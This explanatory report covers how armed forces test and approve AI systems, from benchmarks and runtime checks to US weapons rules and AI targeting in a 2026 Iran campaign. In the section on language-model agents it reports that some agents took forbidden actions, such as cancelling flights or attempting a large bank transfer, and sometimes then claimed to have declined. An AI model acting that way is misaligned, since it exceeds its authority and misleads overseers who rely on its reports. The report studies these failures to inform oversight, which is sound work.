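Larwood and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Unusual data might make its recommendations change often or become hard to understand. Controllers might then ignore the AI, or follow it without understanding it. In the December 2023 incident that inspired the example, a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to let an aircraft with a fuel emergency land earlier. The framework is a sensible way to find problems, but Larwood and colleagues didn't test whether teams that use it build safer systems.

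### Systems that report their own competence

A human can prepare for a handover if the system warns that one is likely. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) to develop systems that keep assessing their own performance. DARPA (2019) said that autonomous systems couldn't tell their users when a change in weather or lighting affected their competence. DARPA's *CAML* adds that they couldn't communicate how complete their training was for a task or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions.

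According to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019), DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations. Field (2019) compares the aim to choosing a driverless car that is better in the rain. Both sources describe what DARPA hoped to achieve, so they aren't evidence that it succeeded.

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, imagines an unmanned vehicle that tries to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The vehicle could tell its operator how likely a plan is to succeed before it sets off, and later report if the mission isn't going as expected. The operator could reject the plan or make the vehicle drive more cautiously. Israelsen counts anything about a system that changes a user's trust as an "assurance", whether or not it makes that trust more accurate. An army would want to check that the vehicle's estimates were calibrated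 before its operators relied on them.

### What works for language-model agents

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention directly on agents, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

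They tested 17 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. The models did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when sources conflicted, which is worrying for intelligence work. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that some families of models had become better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

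Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took the forbidden action and then claimed to have declined. Someone who read only the agent's report would count such a run as a safe failure.

A checkpoint outside the agent can block an action before it happens. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a preliminary trial of this approach in 144 simulated staff-management and computing scenarios. One check confirms that the agent has supplied every required detail, another checks the current state of the system, and a third uses a separate language model to judge whether the user has authorised the action. The first two are simple enough to test thoroughly, but the language model can itself make mistakes.

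| Method | Evidence from narrower systems | Evidence from language-model agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-envelope checks | In service as part of Auto GCAS | People can restrict an agent's tools and sources, but can't list everything it may meet |
| Abstention | Works if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | Tested, and still unreliable |
| Conformal prediction | Guarantee proved for new cases that resemble the old ones | Could apply to whole tasks from the same mix, but steps within a task depend on each other |
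| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Good on some corrupted data, unreliable on real-world changes | The benchmarks above used images and simulated control, not agents |
| Runtime assurance | In service with human pilots, and simulated with a neural network | Early trials of checkpoints in simulated office work |

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same switch to a verified backup for machines controlled partly by large general-purpose models. The paper is a research agenda. Such a backup is easier to write for a vehicle than for an agent that drafts plans.

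Simple limits on what an agent can do are more promising. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have declined. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A bank could set a much lower limit on purpose, which would block larger transfers even if the agent failed to decline them.

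## How do armed forces decide that an AI system is ready to use?

Armed forces mostly leave the decision to senior officials, who judge whether tests and other evidence give enough confidence for the intended use. The main public rules of the United States, Britain and NATO call for testing, ways to limit the harm from failures, and people who understand the system, but they set no maximum failure rate. In 2026 the US military was trying to speed up this process while using AI to help choose targets in a war. Its independent test office was much smaller than two years earlier.

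### The American rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the main American rules. They cover autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by early September, so a newer version may change some of these rules.

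Under the 2023 text, testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" in three things:

- The weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".
- It will finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- It is "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures".

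Here, "minimize" means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, since reducing them as far as possible would mean never firing the weapon. The directive doesn't specify what level is acceptable. It assigns one under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and states that the standard of evidence should fit the possible consequences of attacking the wrong target.

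Many autonomous weapons need two approvals from senior officials:

| Decision | Who must approve | Some of what they must verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design limits when and where the weapon attacks, there is a plan for realistic tests, and lawyers have done a preliminary review |
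| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests have assessed reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action; operators have adequate training; monitoring is in place; the legal review is complete |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals, and so are some supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Systems like Patriot and Aegis would probably be exempt, despite their record of accidents. They would still have to be tested, but three senior officials wouldn't have to agree that the tests were good enough.

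An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Moving a weapon that relies on the vehicle classifier from dry plains to a river delta might count, but someone has to notice the difference and decide that it is substantial.

The services must also train operators and commanders to understand a weapon's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" under realistic conditions. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring that failures be predictable, but it doesn't explicitly require testers to identify the conditions in which a weapon fails, or to check that operators can recognise those conditions. A warning as vague as the one Patriot crews received might satisfy the training requirement.

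Before fielding, officials must verify that the weapon can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement would have been useful at Dhahran in 1991, where the Patriot correction existed before the attack but arrived a day late. A realistic test would therefore have to include getting the new software to the unit.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's separate section on testing. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, covers notification of these waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews.

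The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. If the classifier is part of a weapon and points out targets to its operator, the directive applies. If the same classifier runs in a separate intelligence program, the directive may not apply, even though the classifier's mistakes could lead to the same deaths. The directive requires tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust, but leaves the methods to other guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore partly wrong to report that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

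### Principles for other military AI

Broader principles cover AI outside weapons. Under the American principles, which the directive reproduces, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The principles also state that people should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. NATO's 2021 principles are nearly the same on both points. NATO doesn't approve its members' weapons, so each country's officials decide whether the evidence is good enough.

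The British Ministry of Defence's principles, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), require AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The word "demonstrably" means that a system that works well wouldn't qualify without evidence. The ministry also wants regular reviews of performance, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new context. A separate principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, implements these principles by assigning duties to project teams and making named senior officers responsible for overseeing them.

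A "well-defined use" is easy to specify for the classifier, such as labelling vehicles in daylight pictures from one type of drone. It is much harder to specify for a language model that officers can ask about anything. Testers could define the use as "summarising intelligence reports", but that covers both a report on supplies and a report on whether a building is a school.

It isn't clear how closely project teams follow such principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey in which GAO, the auditors who investigated the Dhahran failure, questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after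 deployment. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. Still, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system can't promise that its test evidence will stay current. The Pentagon division that helps teach the principles had authority to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026.

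### Why the law of armed conflict requires foresight

Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, forbids attacks that commanders expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage they anticipate. It also classes an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects commanders can't limit as the law requires. Commanders have to apply both rules before they know the result of an attack, so they must be able to foresee roughly what a weapon will do.

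Suppose an autonomous weapon searches for rocket launchers in an area that also contains 40 civilian lorries. It mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers in clear air and 20 per cent in fog, and 2.5 per cent of days are foggy. Its average error rate is therefore about 1.5 per cent (0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 20). If the weapon examined every lorry, a commander who knew only the average would expect about 0.6 mistaken attacks, but the expected number on a foggy day is eight. A commander judging proportionality in good faith could therefore underestimate the number of mistaken attacks by a factor of more than ten.

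The commander could also limit the effects without knowing about the fog. If the weapon could search only a stretch of road with three lorries on it, the expected number of mistaken attacks would be 0.6 even in fog. This is a good reason for the directive's limits on time and area, which reduce mistaken attacks even if no one has found their cause.

The law doesn't require commanders to foresee every effect. An artillery commander can't predict where each shell will land, but can know how widely the shells will scatter. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that people using an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Whether that makes an attack unlawful depends on how well they can predict and limit the pattern of strikes. Predictability alone doesn't make an attack lawful, because a commander can foresee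 excessive harm and order the attack anyway.

### Should unpredictable weapons be illegal?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its 2021 position describes unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Whether a weapon is unpredictable depends partly on how people use it, so one that is predictable at sea might be banned in a city.

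The word "sufficiently" is hard to define. A commander may still be able to judge the likely harm from a weapon that makes random errors in 1 per cent of cases. A weapon with an average error rate of 0.5 per cent could be less acceptable if all of its errors might hit one crowded market. To apply the ban, states would have to agree which aspects of failure people must be able to predict, and who would check.

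Countries haven't even agreed on whether rules for autonomous weapons should be binding. A review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, considered the question. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the conference. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time.

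The United States, Russia and Israel were among the states that opposed them. In earlier rounds, the United States argued that existing law already governs these weapons and that states should apply it through national reviews and good practice. Existing law does apply, as A News notes, but it leaves each country to judge its own weapons, often in secret. Supporters of a treaty want specific limits that countries can hold each other to.

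The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it will be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the accord and recommend what legal status it should have.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. It appealed to states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had supported a month earlier in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). For now, national officials will still decide whether an autonomous weapon is predictable enough.

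### Pressure to adopt AI faster

In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy that calls for the military to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release. As Kane and Chaudhry explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, unless those requirements are in a statute. Much of the testing for AI comes from department policy rather than statute, so the board can waive it.

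Thirty days could be enough for some tests. If testers ran 100 copies of a model at once and each trial took ten minutes, they could finish the 2,995 trials needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in about five hours. Tests with people take much longer. If 20 officers each complete six realistic exercises a day, 2,995 exercises take 25 days, and repeated exercises by the same officers are hardly independent. Someone also has to write the exercises and decide on the right answers beforehand.

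In March, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a common evaluation system that could test any developer's model as soon as it came out. Peck reports in Military Times that the system should simulate damaged networks, attack the models with hostile prompts, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, which a test of the model by itself can't do. The request describes what the Pentagon wants, so it isn't evidence that such a system works.

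The June presidential memorandum also directs agencies both to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry criticise it for not specifying which office is responsible for assurance and for requiring deployment of new models within a month. The one-month deadline appears in the January strategy but not in the memorandum's published text. The memorandum also gives the secretary of war and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, and calls for a plan for an AI test range if money is available. Their criticism of the funding is stronger, because the memorandum directs no new money to any of this work.

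The same month, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, whose AI agents will give commanders information and options. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". If the agents only advise, they may fall outside Directive 3000.09. Some of the hardest systems to test could then reach users without the senior review that the directive requires for autonomous weapons.

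According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

### Fewer independent testers

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new American weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who build or buy them. Directive 3000.09 gives it a large role, including approving test plans for major weapons and setting standards for collecting data after weapons are fielded.

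In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of good systems. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the staff at 94 before the order and 46 after it. A Pentagon spokesman told reporters in a statement published by DefenseScoop that the change returned the office to its legally defined role and gave the services "greater trust".

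GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines the effects of the reorganisation. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025, a fall of 35 per cent. It oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects using a faster route for developing weapons. Remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, often outside their fields. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies.

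Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it didn't identify any that had. That is weak reassurance, since a smaller test office would also be less likely to discover such a case.

Testing of autonomous weapons may also move closer to the people who use them. In September 2026 Hegseth began Project Agincourt, a plan for a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Its testers would know how soldiers use the weapons in practice and could pass warnings directly to trainers. But they would judge weapons that their own organisation was under pressure to deploy.

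### AI targeting in the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir. According to press reports they cite, the system helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

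These numbers show that the military used AI-supported targeting on a large scale, but not how many of the targets were wrong, how many mistakes people caught, or how the results compared with those of human analysts working alone. An error rate of 1 per cent, for example, would mean 10 wrong targets in the first 1,000, but the real rate could be higher or lower.

The pace doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One officer reviewing them all could hardly have checked them carefully, but with 20 reviewers always on duty, each target could have had almost half an hour of one reviewer's time. To judge the checks, investigators would need to know how many reviewers there were, what evidence they saw besides the AI's recommendation and how often they rejected it.

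At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that targeting could outpace people's ability to verify it. Experiments on automation bias make this plausible, but the warning isn't a measurement of what happened in Iran.

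The Pentagon has been investigating a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. It is not established whether AI helped choose the target. If it did, investigators would still have to find out whether the error came from the AI, old data it relied on, or the people who approved the strike, because each would need a different remedy.

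### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth said the company had to allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic sued after President Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk.

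Neither demand establishes how often Claude would fail in a weapon. The dispute matters for reliability partly because it raises the question of who may decide that a model isn't ready for some use. The developer knows more about how it trained and tested the model, while the military knows more about the mission and is responsible for the result. Legal permission to use a model in a weapon isn't evidence that the model is reliable enough, so the Pentagon would still need that evidence even if it won the argument over contracts.

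A supplier can also cause failures by withdrawing a model or changing it. The June memorandum says that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on modifications could help testers as well as commanders, because an unannounced update can make earlier test results irrelevant. But it could do harm if it delayed the correction of a dangerous fault.

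In May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI companies authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight. This makes the military less dependent on any single supplier and lets officers compare answers from different models. It also gives testers more models to examine, each with its own weaknesses. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon hasn't expanded its evaluation staff and equipment to match.

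### Does faster use save lives or cost them?

Hegseth said in a January speech that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has also said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that accepting more uncertainty when buying equipment can protect soldiers who would otherwise have to fight without it.

Using a system before testing is finished can be right. Suppose a base loses two soldiers a month to drones, and a new defence system would halve the losses. Testing the system for another six months before using it would mean six more deaths on average. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has a flaw that would make it shoot down a friendly aircraft, and that the tests would have an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the aircraft carries 10 people, the tests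 would save 1.6 lives on average (0.2 × 0.8 × 10), so the army should use the system now. If it carries 50, they would save eight, so the army should wait unless it can keep such aircraft away.

A memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 applies this reasoning to counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. When tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim or time-limited approval while they finish the paperwork. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

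Avoiding duplicate reviews seems sensible when a system and its operating conditions stay the same. It is riskier when the system learns or a unit uses it somewhere new, because the earlier review may no longer apply. Time limits help by forcing someone to look at the evidence again.

Use in the field can also reveal failures that testers miss. Data from Israeli crews showed that Patriot lost accuracy the longer it ran, but the crew at Dhahran still didn't know when to restart the system. Evidence from use helps only if someone collects it, understands it and gives operators a usable instruction in time. With AI targeting, even collecting it is hard, because a destroyed lorry may remain in the records as a destroyed rocket launcher unless someone checks.

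Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers to adoption should have been removed sooner. But they argue that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust "a model whose failure modes no one has mapped" and then bypass it. They also worry that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates will make operators trust a model too much. Both could happen, with some officers rejecting good advice and others accepting bad advice, because no one would have told them which advice was good.

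As evidence that models are unreliable, they cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so it is weak evidence of the error rates of models in late 2026. But their argument about unmapped failures doesn't depend on those numbers. A newer model may fail less often, but officers can't know where it fails if nobody has run the tests that would show them.

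How much testing an AI system needs before use depends partly on how easily an early failure could be noticed and reversed. An army could let officers start using a new model within days to search archive photographs, checking its answers against known ones, but keep it away from targeting until testers had found its main weaknesses. Earlier testing would also help, because a programme could learn that its classifier fails in fog while the developers still had time to fix it. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's test policies were not fully consistent with the practice of leading product developers, who involve testers from the start, test repeatedly and collect users' feedback throughout.
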